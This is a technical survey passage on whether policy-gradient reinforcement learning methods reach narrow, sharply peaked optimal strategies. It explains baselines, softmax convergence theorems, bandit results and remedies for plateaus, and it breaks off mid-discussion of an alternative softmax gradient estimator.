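# Whether policy-gradient reinforcement learning reaches sharply peaked optimal strategies

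## Policy gradients and narrow optima

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Policy-gradient methods, one of its main families, start with a program that acts partly at random, run it, and adjust its parameters to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Engineers use these methods to train robot controllers and game-playing programs, and to further train language models after their initial training on text.

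Policy-gradient methods improve a program's behaviour in small steps, using data from that behaviour. This works well when small changes are enough to produce better results. In some tasks, however, the best strategy is rewarded only when the program executes it almost exactly, while a nearby strategy earns less reward but tolerates mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether training finds the best strategy in these tasks, and about whether settling for the more tolerant one is always an error.

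### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent (the program that learns) is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward $r$ and moves to a new state. A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ stands for all the numbers that training can adjust, such as the weights of a neural network.

The return is the total reward of an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Many tasks use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards:

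$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Training aims to maximise $J(\theta)$, the average discounted return of the policy with parameters $\theta$. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that $J$ is not concave in general, even when the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state. So the standard guarantee of convex optimisation, that every stationary point is a global maximum, does not apply.

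### The gradient and how to estimate it

Let $\tau$ be an episode, that is, a full sequence of states and actions. Its probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a product: the chance of the starting state, then at every step the probability of the action and the probability of the environment's response to it. The average return is a sum over all possible episodes,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

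Now differentiate with respect to $\theta$, using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the environment's responses do not depend on $\theta$, so their terms vanish, which leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\Big].$$

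An action cannot change rewards that came before it, so one may also replace $R(\tau)$ by the discounted rewards from step $t$ onwards. This is the policy gradient theorem for episodes. For tasks that never end, Agarwal and colleagues give it as

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and $d$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state.

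The formula is convenient because it contains no derivative of the environment. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this avoids differentiating through the distribution of states, and that the theorem also holds for deep networks. But both averages are taken over the states the current policy visits and the actions it samples, which causes most of the trouble with narrow optima.

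Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described the basic algorithm, which he named REINFORCE. In its episodic form, the agent plays an episode, receives one number at the end, and changes its parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is the baseline, a reference value. Williams proved that with a common step size the average update is proportional to the gradient, so the estimate is unbiased but noisy. Credit is coarse because every action in the episode gets the same multiplier. In a losing game, a good move becomes less likely along with the blunder that lost it. The difference between them emerges only over many episodes.

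In practice, the agent plays a batch of episodes, averages the updates, and takes one step. It then discards the batch and plays again with the new policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this routine for robots and notes that the gradient is only a local direction in parameter space, so following it does not guarantee a globally best policy.

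### What the baseline does

Suppose every episode of some task pays between 100 and 101. Without a baseline, REINFORCE pushes hard in favour of whatever the agent just did, and only the small differences between pushes carry information. Subtract 100.5 and the better half of the episodes push up while the worse half push down. The subtraction leaves the average update alone, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. Probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and

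$$\sum_a b(s)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The usual justification for a baseline, as in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is that it reduces the variance of the gradient estimate and so speeds up learning. This is true of many tasks but seems incomplete. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2023) studies a natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, on a problem with a single state and a handful of actions. The estimator divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it, so its variance grows without limit as probabilities approach zero. A baseline leaves the variance unbounded but makes the updates less aggressive. With positive rewards and no baseline, every action the agent draws becomes more likely, including the bad ones, and a lucky run of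 draws can push an inferior action's probability very close to 1. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that, under this update, the agent can with positive probability go on choosing inferior actions forever. With the current average return as the baseline, a below-average action becomes less likely when the agent draws it. The result concerns one update rule, and plain REINFORCE is gentler, but it suggests that a baseline affects which policy the agent ends up with as well as how fast it gets there.

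Two common descendants of REINFORCE are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO clips its objective to discourage updates that move action probabilities far from those of the policy that gathered the data. GRPO, often used in work on language models, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

### Softmax and Gaussian policies

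When the agent picks from a list of actions, it usually has a softmax policy. Each action has a score, called a logit, and the policy exponentiates the scores and normalises them:

$$\pi_\theta(a)=\frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

No action ever has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The best policy in these problems is deterministic, so training can only approach it, with logits that grow without limit. For a task with a single decision, where action $a$ pays $r(a)$, the gradient takes a form that explains a lot of what comes later:

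$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_a}=\pi_\theta(a)\,\big(r(a)-J\big).$$

An action's logit rises if the action earns more reward than the current average, but the size of the rise scales with the action's probability. An excellent action with a probability of one in a thousand gets a thousandth of the increase it would get if the agent always took it and the average stayed the same. In sampled training, the agent draws such an action once in a thousand tries on average and gathers no data on it in between. The gradient also shrinks when the policy is nearly deterministic but suboptimal, which Agarwal and colleagues call "an issue of significant practical relevance".

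For continuous actions such as steering angles and motor torques, the standard choice is a Gaussian policy. The agent draws its action $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so if an action above the mean earns more than the baseline, the mean moves up.

Some systems learn $\sigma$ and others fix it, and the choice matters a good deal for narrow optima. *The Policy of Truth* (Recht, 2018) points out that choosing actions at random can never yield a higher average reward than the best fixed action. Optimising over random policies therefore leaves the maximum reward unchanged if the family includes the deterministic ones. A Gaussian with fixed $\sigma$ excludes them, so even the best policy in that family has an average reward below the maximum, by an amount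 that depends on how steeply the reward drops around the best action.

### Learning from one's own samples

Williams assumed that the learner explores through randomness in its own output. Other approaches separate exploration from learning. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the value of each action and chooses based on those estimates, while the designer adds a separate rule for exploration and can change it without altering what the agent has learned. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) contrasts this with direct policy optimisation, which relies on the randomness of the policy it is optimising for exploration.

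This creates a feedback loop in which the agent tries likely actions more often and so estimates their value better than that of unlikely ones. An action that looked bad in a few early tries may never be tried enough to correct the estimate. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, note that one often cannot tell exploration from exploitation in these algorithms, and that softmax and Gaussian policies do not by themselves guarantee enough randomness for fast convergence to the best policy.

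The most common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its action distribution spread out, to stop it from becoming deterministic too early. The bonus adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to the reward for each action, so unlikely actions get a larger bonus. The average bonus in a state is $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy there, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

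The bonus changes what the agent maximises, and Bolland and colleagues show the effect in a simple task. A car starts at rest on the higher of two valley floors, which are separated by a peak, and earns more the lower it sits. The policy is a Gaussian with two adjustable numbers, one for how hard the car pushes in proportion to its distance from the target and one for the noise. The return has a global maximum, where the car crosses the peak, and a local maximum where gradient ascent can get stuck. With a larger bonus the local maximum disappears, but the remaining maximum moves away from the policy that earns most. A bonus for spreading out over positions in the valley (a relative of the action-entropy bonus) avoided both problems at a weight of 0.1, leaving a single maximum where the policy came within 1 unit of the best return. However, it required estimating how often the car visits each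 position for every setting of the parameters, which Bolland and colleagues say would not scale to complex problems.

### Four meanings of "sharp"

People call an optimum sharp, or peaked, in at least four senses, and they tend to switch between them when arguing about whether reinforcement learning can find sharp optima.

Sometimes "narrow" means that the action must be precise. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if its action lands within 0.1 of a target and nothing otherwise. A Gaussian policy centred exactly on the target earns 0.68 on average with $\sigma=0.1$, but only 0.16 with $\sigma=0.5$. Both policies have the correct mean, so the second misses most of the reward only because of its noise.

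A long sequence of actions can be just as brittle even if none of its actions has to be precise. On a combination lock, for example, each digit is a coarse choice among ten, but a single wrong digit keeps the lock shut.

A policy can also be sharp in the sense that it puts nearly all its probability on one action, whatever the reward. An agent that takes a safe, mediocre option 99.9% of the time has a very concentrated policy but is far from a narrow optimum. The two senses are easy to confuse because executing a brittle strategy well does require a concentrated policy.

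Finally, a network can be at a sharp point in parameter space, where small changes to its weights change the return a lot. This is separate from how the return responds to changes in action.

A narrow optimum here means a best strategy whose return falls steeply when its actions change slightly. This happens either because one action must be precise or because a long sequence of actions must all be right. A safe strategy has a lower best-case return but loses little when the agent makes mistakes.

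### Ten choices in a row

In a hypothetical example, an agent first chooses between a safe option, which pays 0.5 and ends the episode, and a narrow route with ten binary choices. The narrow route pays 1 if all ten choices are right and 0 otherwise. The best strategy is to take the narrow route and get every choice right.

If the agent gets each choice right with probability $p$, independently, the narrow route is worth $p^{10}$ on average.

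| Accuracy per choice | Average return of the narrow route | Better first move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00098 | safe option |
| 80% | 0.11 | safe option |
| 90% | 0.35 | safe option |
| 93.3% | 0.50 | equal |
| 95% | 0.60 | narrow route |
| 99% | 0.90 | narrow route |

Even for an agent with 90% accuracy, the safe option is worth nearly 50% more than the narrow route.

The agent may never see the narrow route rewarded. A uniform policy gets all ten choices right once in 1,024 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success is about 9% after 100 attempts and reaches 95% after roughly 3,000. A fast simulator can easily run that many attempts, but a physical robot might not be able to. Each additional choice doubles the expected number of attempts, so with thirty choices a uniform policy succeeds about once in a billion attempts.

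Whether the gradient points towards the narrow route is a separate matter, and the answer splits in two. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent enters the route. The average return is

$$J=q\,p^{10}+(1-q)\times 0.5.$$

The slope with respect to $p$ is $10\,q\,p^9$, which is positive, so the gradient always pushes towards getting the choices right. The slope with respect to $q$ is $p^{10}-0.5$, which is negative until accuracy passes 93.3%. For most of training, the gradient therefore makes the agent better at the route but less likely to take it. For a softmax policy that starts uniform everywhere, the initial push on the logit of the safe option is 511 times as large as the push towards the right answer on any one of the ten choices.

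With the starting average return of about 0.25 as the baseline, an episode with the safe option scores +0.25, a failed attempt at the narrow route scores −0.25, and the rare success scores +0.75. Nearly all the early updates therefore make the agent less likely to enter the route. With a step size of 0.1 and one update per episode, and leaving the rare successes out of the calculation, the agent's probability of entering falls from 50% to about 13% after 100 episodes and to about 1% after 1,000. By then it has tried the route some 55 times, with about a 5% chance of having succeeded even once. The gradient on the ten choices never turned against the right answers, but it shrank along with $q$ because the agent rarely entered the route, where it could learn them.

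Whether the narrow route is still best for an agent that makes mistakes depends on where the mistakes come from. If they are only a stage of training, and the agent could reach 99% accuracy with practice, then steering away from the route at 80% is a loss. This can happen because the gradient depends on the agent's present accuracy, not on the accuracy it could reach. If the errors are permanent, the safe option is the right one. A motor might slip one time in ten, or the designer might fix $\sigma$ or keep an entropy bonus that keeps the policy random. For such an agent a return of 0.5 beats 0.35, and it would be odd to call the outcome a failure of optimisation.

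These three questions (discovery, direction, and what is best under error) have different answers in the same small task, but people often treat a failure on one as proof about another. An agent's failure to find the narrow route is not evidence about whether its noise would have made the route worthless. If the agent does find the route and then leaves it, another route may be better given its errors.

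Much of the disagreement in the literature arises because researchers treat different questions as decisive. Some point to convergence theorems, which show that under stated conditions policy gradients reach the best policy, however narrow it is. Others argue that the agent stalls on the way, or puts nearly all its probability on an inferior action before it has sampled the better one enough. A third view is that the agent's own randomness favours safer strategies, because a policy gradient increases the return averaged over the agent's action noise. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* shows formally that this average is smoother than the original objective but also departs from it.

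## The case that policy gradients reach the optimum

Because the average return $J$ is not concave, gradient ascent could get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. Since 2019, several groups have proved that there are no such maxima in problems with finitely many states and actions and a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate logit for every action in every state. In these problems, the agent may stay near the safe strategy for a long time, but it eventually moves away.

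### Why a shortfall leaves a way up

The simplest case is a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If this policy earns less than the best policy, the shortfall equals an average, over the states the best policy visits, of how much the best policy's action improves on the current policy's usual behaviour there. Because that average is positive, there is at least one state where changing a single action and then following the current policy as before raises the return. Shifting a little probability onto that action therefore raises the return too.

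Agarwal and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

$$J^*-J(\pi)\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)}\;\cdot\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla_\pi J(\pi).$$

Here $J^*$ is the best achievable return, and $d^*$ and $d^\pi$ are the shares of time spent in each state under the best policy and the current one. The last factor is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy. If no direction gives a gain and the ratio is finite, the right-hand side is zero and the policy is optimal. This property, called gradient domination, means that the slope limits how far the policy's return can be below $J^*$.

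The ratio matters a great deal, though. In the ten-choice task of the previous section, the best policy always reaches the state where nine choices have gone right and one remains. A uniform policy reaches it once in 1,024 episodes, so the ratio is 1,024. The gradient can then be close to zero while the policy's expected reward is still far below the optimum, even though there is no suboptimal local maximum.

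Agarwal and colleagues show that gradient ascent directly on the probabilities comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return in a finite number of steps. Their bound on that number is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, the number of states, the number of actions, and the square of a similar ratio with the starting distribution in place of $d^\pi$.

### Why softmax makes the proof harder

Most agents adjust logits, and the slope for a logit is

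$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a),$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much action $a$ beats the policy's average in state $s$. The factor $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ can make this slope tiny even when the action has a large advantage, so a vanishing gradient no longer proves that the policy is good. The maximum also lies infinitely far away, because the logits have to grow without limit.

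Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove global convergence for exact gradient ascent. The return from every state approaches its maximum as the number of steps goes to infinity, provided that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state and the step size is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$.

The proof is by contradiction. With steps this small, the return from every state rises or stays level at each update, so it converges. Suppose that, at the limit, some action in some state still has a higher value than the policy does there. The gradient goes to zero, so the probability of that action must go to zero too. But its advantage is positive from some step on, so its logit keeps rising. Its probability can then go to zero only if another logit goes to infinity, and most of the proof shows that the dynamics of gradient ascent rule this out.

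### The speed of convergence

The theorem gives no convergence rate. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves one, and the argument is short enough to follow for a single decision among $K$ actions with rewards between 0 and 1.

Let $\delta$ be the gap between the best reward and the current average, and let $a^*$ be the best action. They show that the length of the gradient is at least $\pi_\theta(a^*)\,\delta$. They also use the fact that $J$ bends only moderately, so that a step of size 2/5 gains at least a fifth of the squared gradient length. Together these give

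$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\frac{c^2}{5}\,\delta_t^2,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action falls to at any point in training. The convergence theorem guarantees that $c$ is above zero, because the best action's probability ends up near 1 and is never exactly 0 on the way.

From a uniform start, the best action's probability only rises, so $c=1/K$ and the bound is $5K^2/t$. From other starts, it can fall before it rises. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. When the best action instead starts at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05, the policy takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action.

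The softmax gradient explains the difference. In the bad start, the average reward is about 0.15, so both good actions have large advantages, but the runner-up's logit gets a gradient 4.4 times as large because the agent chooses it five times as often. The agent soon chooses the runner-up most of the time, and the average climbs to about 0.9. After that, the best action's logit grows slowly, because its gradient is an advantage of only 0.1 multiplied by a tiny probability. The bound shows what the speed depends on, but it greatly overestimates the number of steps in the actual run. With $c$ at 0.01 or lower, it guarantees a gap below 0.05 only after a million steps or more.

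The $1/t$ rate also holds for tasks with many states. In these tasks, $c$ is the lowest probability of the optimal action in any state at any time, and the bound also depends on the number of states, the discount and the starting distribution. Mei and colleagues also prove that plain softmax policy gradient with step sizes up to 1 cannot converge faster than order $1/t$ in the long run, because the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes deterministic.

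### Faster convergence with an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ prevents this fading, because the policy that maximises reward plus bonus gives every action a positive probability. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent then converges at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Cutting the error to a thousandth then takes about three times as long as cutting it to a tenth, compared with about a hundred times as long at a $1/t$ rate. The agent converges to the policy that maximises reward plus bonus, which differs slightly from the policy that earns the most reward.

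A guarantee of linear convergence still allows extremely slow progress when the bonus weight $\tau$ is small. For a single decision with step size $\eta\le1/\tau$, each step multiplies the error by at most $1-\tau\eta\min_a\pi_\theta(a)$, so the guaranteed speed depends on the probability of the least likely action. If two actions pay 1 and 0, $\tau=0.1$, and the step size is the largest permitted, the worse action ends up with a probability of about 0.000045, and the bound allows some 22,000 steps for each reduction of the error by a factor of $e$. Halving $\tau$ raises that number to almost 500 million.

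One way to reach the original optimum is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most likely one, then switch the bonus off. Mei and colleagues show that the $1/t$ bound then holds with a constant no worse than $1/K$, whatever the initial policy. The number of steps in the first phase may grow like $e^{1/\tau}$, and choosing when to switch requires knowing the gap between the best and second-best actions.

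These results all use a table of logits. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the linear rate to continuous states and actions. Its policies are log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of an action is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action, up to normalisation. The same weights serve every state, so the agent can't correct one state in isolation, and the tabular argument no longer applies. Chen and colleagues instead show that the entropy penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, which keeps the weights in a bounded region where the gradient stays informative.

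This holds for trigonometric features, for example, but fails for the piecewise-linear "hat" functions common in numerical engineering. The proof also requires the features to reproduce the action values of every policy exactly, apart from a term that depends only on the state. This condition is especially strong for a narrow optimum, because if the reward has a thin spike at one steering angle, some combination of the features must have the same spike. The proof also uses exact gradients in continuous time, so it does not directly apply to a neural network learning from samples.

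### When the agent has only samples

Real agents do not have the exact gradient. The cleanest setting for studying samples is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines: the agent has one repeated decision among $K$ actions, called arms, each with a random reward. REINFORCE without a baseline then draws arm $a_t$, receives reward $R_t$, and updates every logit by

$$\theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a+\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[a=a_t]-\pi_\theta(a)\big)R_t.$$

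Standard theory for noisy gradients guarantees that the gradient goes to zero if the step size shrinks over time. This does not establish that the policy reaches the optimum, because every deterministic policy has a zero gradient, including the one that always plays the worst arm.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that the agent converges to the best arm with probability 1 even with a constant step size, if it is small enough. The noise fades without a decaying step size. When the agent draws an arm that it already plays almost always, the factor $1-\pi_\theta(a)$ makes the update tiny. When it draws a rare arm, the update is large, but it seldom draws one. The average squared update therefore shrinks at least in proportion to the true gradient. They also show that no arm's probability falls faster than order $1/t$. Since the sum of $1/t$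 diverges, the agent draws every arm infinitely often.

The expected gap again falls as a constant over $t$, but the constant becomes very large if the best arm's probability ever gets low. In simulations with ten arms, where the best arm started with a probability of 3% or 2%, the agent always found it eventually, but only after long plateaus. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline made the plateaus worse. The agent mostly played a decent but inferior arm, so the baseline was close to that arm's reward, and each rare draw of the best arm raised its probability only slightly.

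The permitted step size is very small and scales with the square of the smallest difference between any two arms. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and proves convergence for any constant step size. This is surprising because, with large steps, the average reward may not improve from one update to the next.

They first show that the agent cannot play one arm forever. Even if it drew the same arm every time, the factor $1-\pi_\theta(a)$ would slow the updates so much that the other arms kept a combined probability of order $1/t$, and that is enough for another draw to come eventually. (The natural policy gradient lacks this brake, which is why it can lock onto a bad arm.)

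Suppose the agent draws the best arm only finitely often, and consider the worst arm that it draws infinitely often. The average reward eventually stays above this arm's expected reward, so the arm's logit has a downward drift and stays bounded above, while the best arm's logit stays bounded below. This arm's probability is therefore at most a constant multiple of the best arm's, which is impossible if the agent draws this arm infinitely often and the best arm only finitely often.

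The accompanying simulations suggest how long convergence can take. The task had four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and the earlier theory would have required a step size below about 0.00007. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At 100, one run in ten was still far from the optimum after a million steps. At 1,000, three in ten were, with nearly all the probability on an inferior arm. The theorem covers these runs too, and one run at 100 did recover after a long stall.

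Regret, the total reward lost compared with always playing the best arm, is a better measure of this loss. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that, in a continuous-time model, convergence holds at every fixed learning rate, but its proof of logarithmic regret needs a small one. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, finds that the learning rate has to be considerably smaller with more than two arms. If it is too large a multiple of the squared gap between the best arm and the runner-up, regret on some problems grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even over long horizons.

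In a follow-up for ordinary discrete rounds, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that the regret over $n$ rounds is at most of order $k\log(k)\log(n)/\eta$ with $k$ arms, provided that

$$\eta\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest shortfalls of the inferior arms. Consider a narrow optimum with 100 arms, where one pays 1, a safe one pays 0.5 and the other 98 pay nothing. If the hidden constant in the bound is 1, it says nothing useful until about 100 million rounds, because before that it exceeds the most the agent could possibly lose. The agent may well do much better than this, but the proof does not show it.

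The current version of *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* corrects a mistake in the convergence argument. Lattimore reports that Baudry and colleagues (2025) also found a small problem in the paper's regret argument. He thinks the corrected regret is probably polylogarithmic, which is slightly worse than the original claim. Convergence to the best arm does not depend on the regret argument.

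### What the assumptions buy

In tasks with a long narrow route, the guarantee of reaching the optimum depends mainly on the condition that every state has some chance of being the starting state. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable starting distribution "circumvents the issues of strategic exploration".

In the ten-choice task, the speed of learning depends heavily on where episodes begin. Suppose the agent starts from a uniform policy and follows the exact gradient. If every episode begins at the first decision, between the safe option and the route, a hand calculation for small steps puts the agent's probability of entering the route below $10^{-118}$ by the time its accuracy passes 93.3%, the level above which entering is better than the safe option. Reaching that accuracy takes the equivalent of more than $10^{117}$ steps of size 1. If episodes instead begin at each of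 the eleven decisions equally often, the agent can practise the last choice without having to make the first nine correctly, then the one before it, and so on. By a similar estimate, it chooses to enter more often than not within a few hundred steps.

So in this task policy gradients still converge without the assumption, but only in theory. It is less clear whether they do so in general. Mei, Xiao and colleagues give an artificial counterexample in which each state leads only back to itself, so the agent learns nothing about states where no episode begins. A designer with a simulator can often start episodes in any state, but a robot in a warehouse usually has to start where it is.

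When a policy has a separate parameter for each state and action, improving behaviour in one state never worsens it in another. Neural networks share parameters across states, and a restricted family of policies can have local optima that a full table of parameters does not. Chen and colleagues recover the guarantee of reaching the optimum for log-linear policies only by assuming that the features fit every policy's action values exactly.

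The basic convergence theorems allow unlimited time, and the constants in their convergence rates can be enormous. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) presents both the convergence theorem of Agarwal and colleagues and a lower bound showing that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or longer.

The theorems for sampled gradients with constant step sizes cover only bandits, which *Small steps no more* lists among its limitations. The sampled-gradient proofs for multi-step tasks that Mei, Zhong and colleagues survey add regularisation, variance reduction or shrinking step sizes. Both bandit convergence theorems also assume that no two arms have the same mean reward. A typical narrow optimum violates this assumption because every near miss gets a reward of exactly zero. Mei, Dai and colleagues believe the result holds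 without the assumption but leave the question open. Lattimore's regret bound allows ties but requires the tiny step size.

### Where the width of the optimum comes in

These theorems hold however narrow the optimum is. In a tabular policy, actions are labels with no distance between them. If action 57 gives a reward of 1 and actions 56 and 58 give 0, shuffling the labels would not change the proofs. A steep drop in reward around the best action therefore cannot by itself create a suboptimal local maximum.

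A narrower peak still increases the constant in the convergence bound. Suppose an agent must choose a number between 0 and 10 and earns 1 only if it lands in a window of width 0.2. If the range is divided into 50 bins, one of which is the window, the bound is $5K^2/t$, where $K$ is the number of bins and $t$ is the number of steps. From a uniform start with exact gradients, this guarantees an average reward of at least 0.95 after 250,000 steps. Halving the window requires 100 bins and raises the number of steps to a million. If the reward instead depends on a narrow set of sequences, the number of steps needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of choices in the sequence.

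The theorems without an entropy bonus also assume that the policy can become as precise as it needs to be, so they don't cover an agent whose errors are permanent. But for a tabular softmax agent that can eliminate its errors and has some chance of starting in each state, the narrowness of the best strategy is not enough to explain a permanent failure to reach it. A prediction that such an agent will settle on the safe strategy has to be based on limited training time or noisy samples.

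## The case that they stall or commit too early

The convergence theorems allow unlimited time, and some of the researchers who proved them have also shown that an agent can do very badly in the meantime. With exact gradients, it can stay near the safe strategy for so long that its eventual escape has no practical value. If it learns from samples, it can also commit prematurely, putting nearly all its probability on an inferior action before it has tried the better one enough.

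### A plateau with three arms

The softmax gradient for a single decision, $\pi(a)(r(a)-J)$, is enough to produce a long stall. In a hypothetical bandit, for example, an agent that already favours a safe arm has an average reward $J$ of 0.883.

| Arm | Reward | Probability | Reward minus average | Gradient of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.117 | 0.00012 |
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.0167 |
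| Worthless | 0 | 0.019 | −0.883 | −0.0168 |

The best arm beats the average by the widest margin, but the agent chooses the safe arm 980 times as often, so the safe arm's logit rises about 140 times as fast. A softmax policy depends only on the differences between logits, so the best arm becomes less likely even though its logit rises.

The safe arm is above average only because the worthless arm brings the average below 0.9. The safe arm's advantage shrinks as the worthless arm becomes less likely, but this happens slowly because the worthless arm's gradient shrinks with its probability. By a hand calculation with exact gradients and a step size of 1, the best arm's probability falls for about 75,000 steps, to roughly 0.00004, and overtakes the safe arm's after about 290,000 steps. For nearly all of that time the average reward stays within 0.001 of 0.9, so the learning curve would look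 as if training had finished.

Most of the delay comes from the worthless arm. If its probability went to the safe arm instead, the best arm would take over after about 5,000 steps. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition under which the best arm gains on the safe one when the policy is nearly deterministic:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{worthless})}\;\ge\;\frac{r(\text{safe})-r(\text{worthless})}{2\,\big(r(\text{best})-r(\text{safe})\big)}.$$

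In the example, the right-hand side is 4.5, while the ratio on the left starts at about 0.05. Halving the gap between the best and safe rewards roughly doubles the threshold. This makes narrow optima harder to reach, because every near miss that earns no reward acts as another worthless arm.

### Repairs for the plateau

Mei and Osband's remedy is to weaken the part of the update that comes from bad actions. The exact policy gradient is a sum with one term per action. Their method multiplies each term by a weight between 0 and 1,

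$$w(a)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{(r(a)-J)\,\cdot\,(-\log\pi(a))}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ is a temperature that the designer chooses. They call the product of advantage and surprise "delight", hence the name of the method. A rare good action gets a weight near 1 and a rare bad action gets a weight near 0. At $T=1$ in the three-arm example, the weights are 0.69 for the best arm, 0.50 for the safe arm and 0.03 for the worthless arm. As $T$ goes to zero, every below-average action drops out of the sum. By hand calculation, the best arm then takes over in fewer than 10,000 steps instead of 290,000.

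Mei and Osband tested the method on the bandit from the previous section on which the plain gradient took more than 7,000 steps to leave the second-best action. They describe the method as orders of magnitude faster. It also recovered faster from bad starts when used to train a neural network to label handwritten digits, treated as a one-step task. However, they give a counterexample in which states share parameters and the method gets stuck at a suboptimal policy, so the tabular guarantee does not carry over to networks.

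Their bound on the escape time for the zero-temperature version, with $K$ arms, is

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{safe})}{\pi_0(\text{best})},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards and $\varepsilon_0$ is the probability that the starting policy leaves for all arms other than the safe one. They call this logarithmic, which is true for a fixed $\varepsilon_0$. But $\varepsilon_0$ is in the denominator, so the bound also grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon_0$ as the starting policy becomes more deterministic. It also requires the best arm to hold at least a $1/K$ share of the leftover probability. In the three-arm example it holds only a twentieth, so the theorem does not cover that start, although the method helps there anyway.

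Another approach is to replace the softmax formula. Mei and other researchers proposed the escort transform in 2020, which sets

$$\pi(a)=\frac{|\theta_a|^p}{\sum_b|\theta_b|^p}$$

for some $p\ge1$. Differentiating this shows why it helps. The gradient for a parameter is now proportional to $\pi(a)^{1-1/p}$ instead of $\pi(a)$. With $p=2$, a probability of 0.001 slows learning by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000, and the safe arm's gradient in the example is 4.5 times the best arm's instead of 140 times.

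Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, keep softmax but change the sampled update. After the agent draws action $A$ and receives reward $R$, the usual update changes the logit of every action $a$ by an amount proportional to

$$(R-b)\big(\mathbf 1[a=A]-\pi(a)\big).$$

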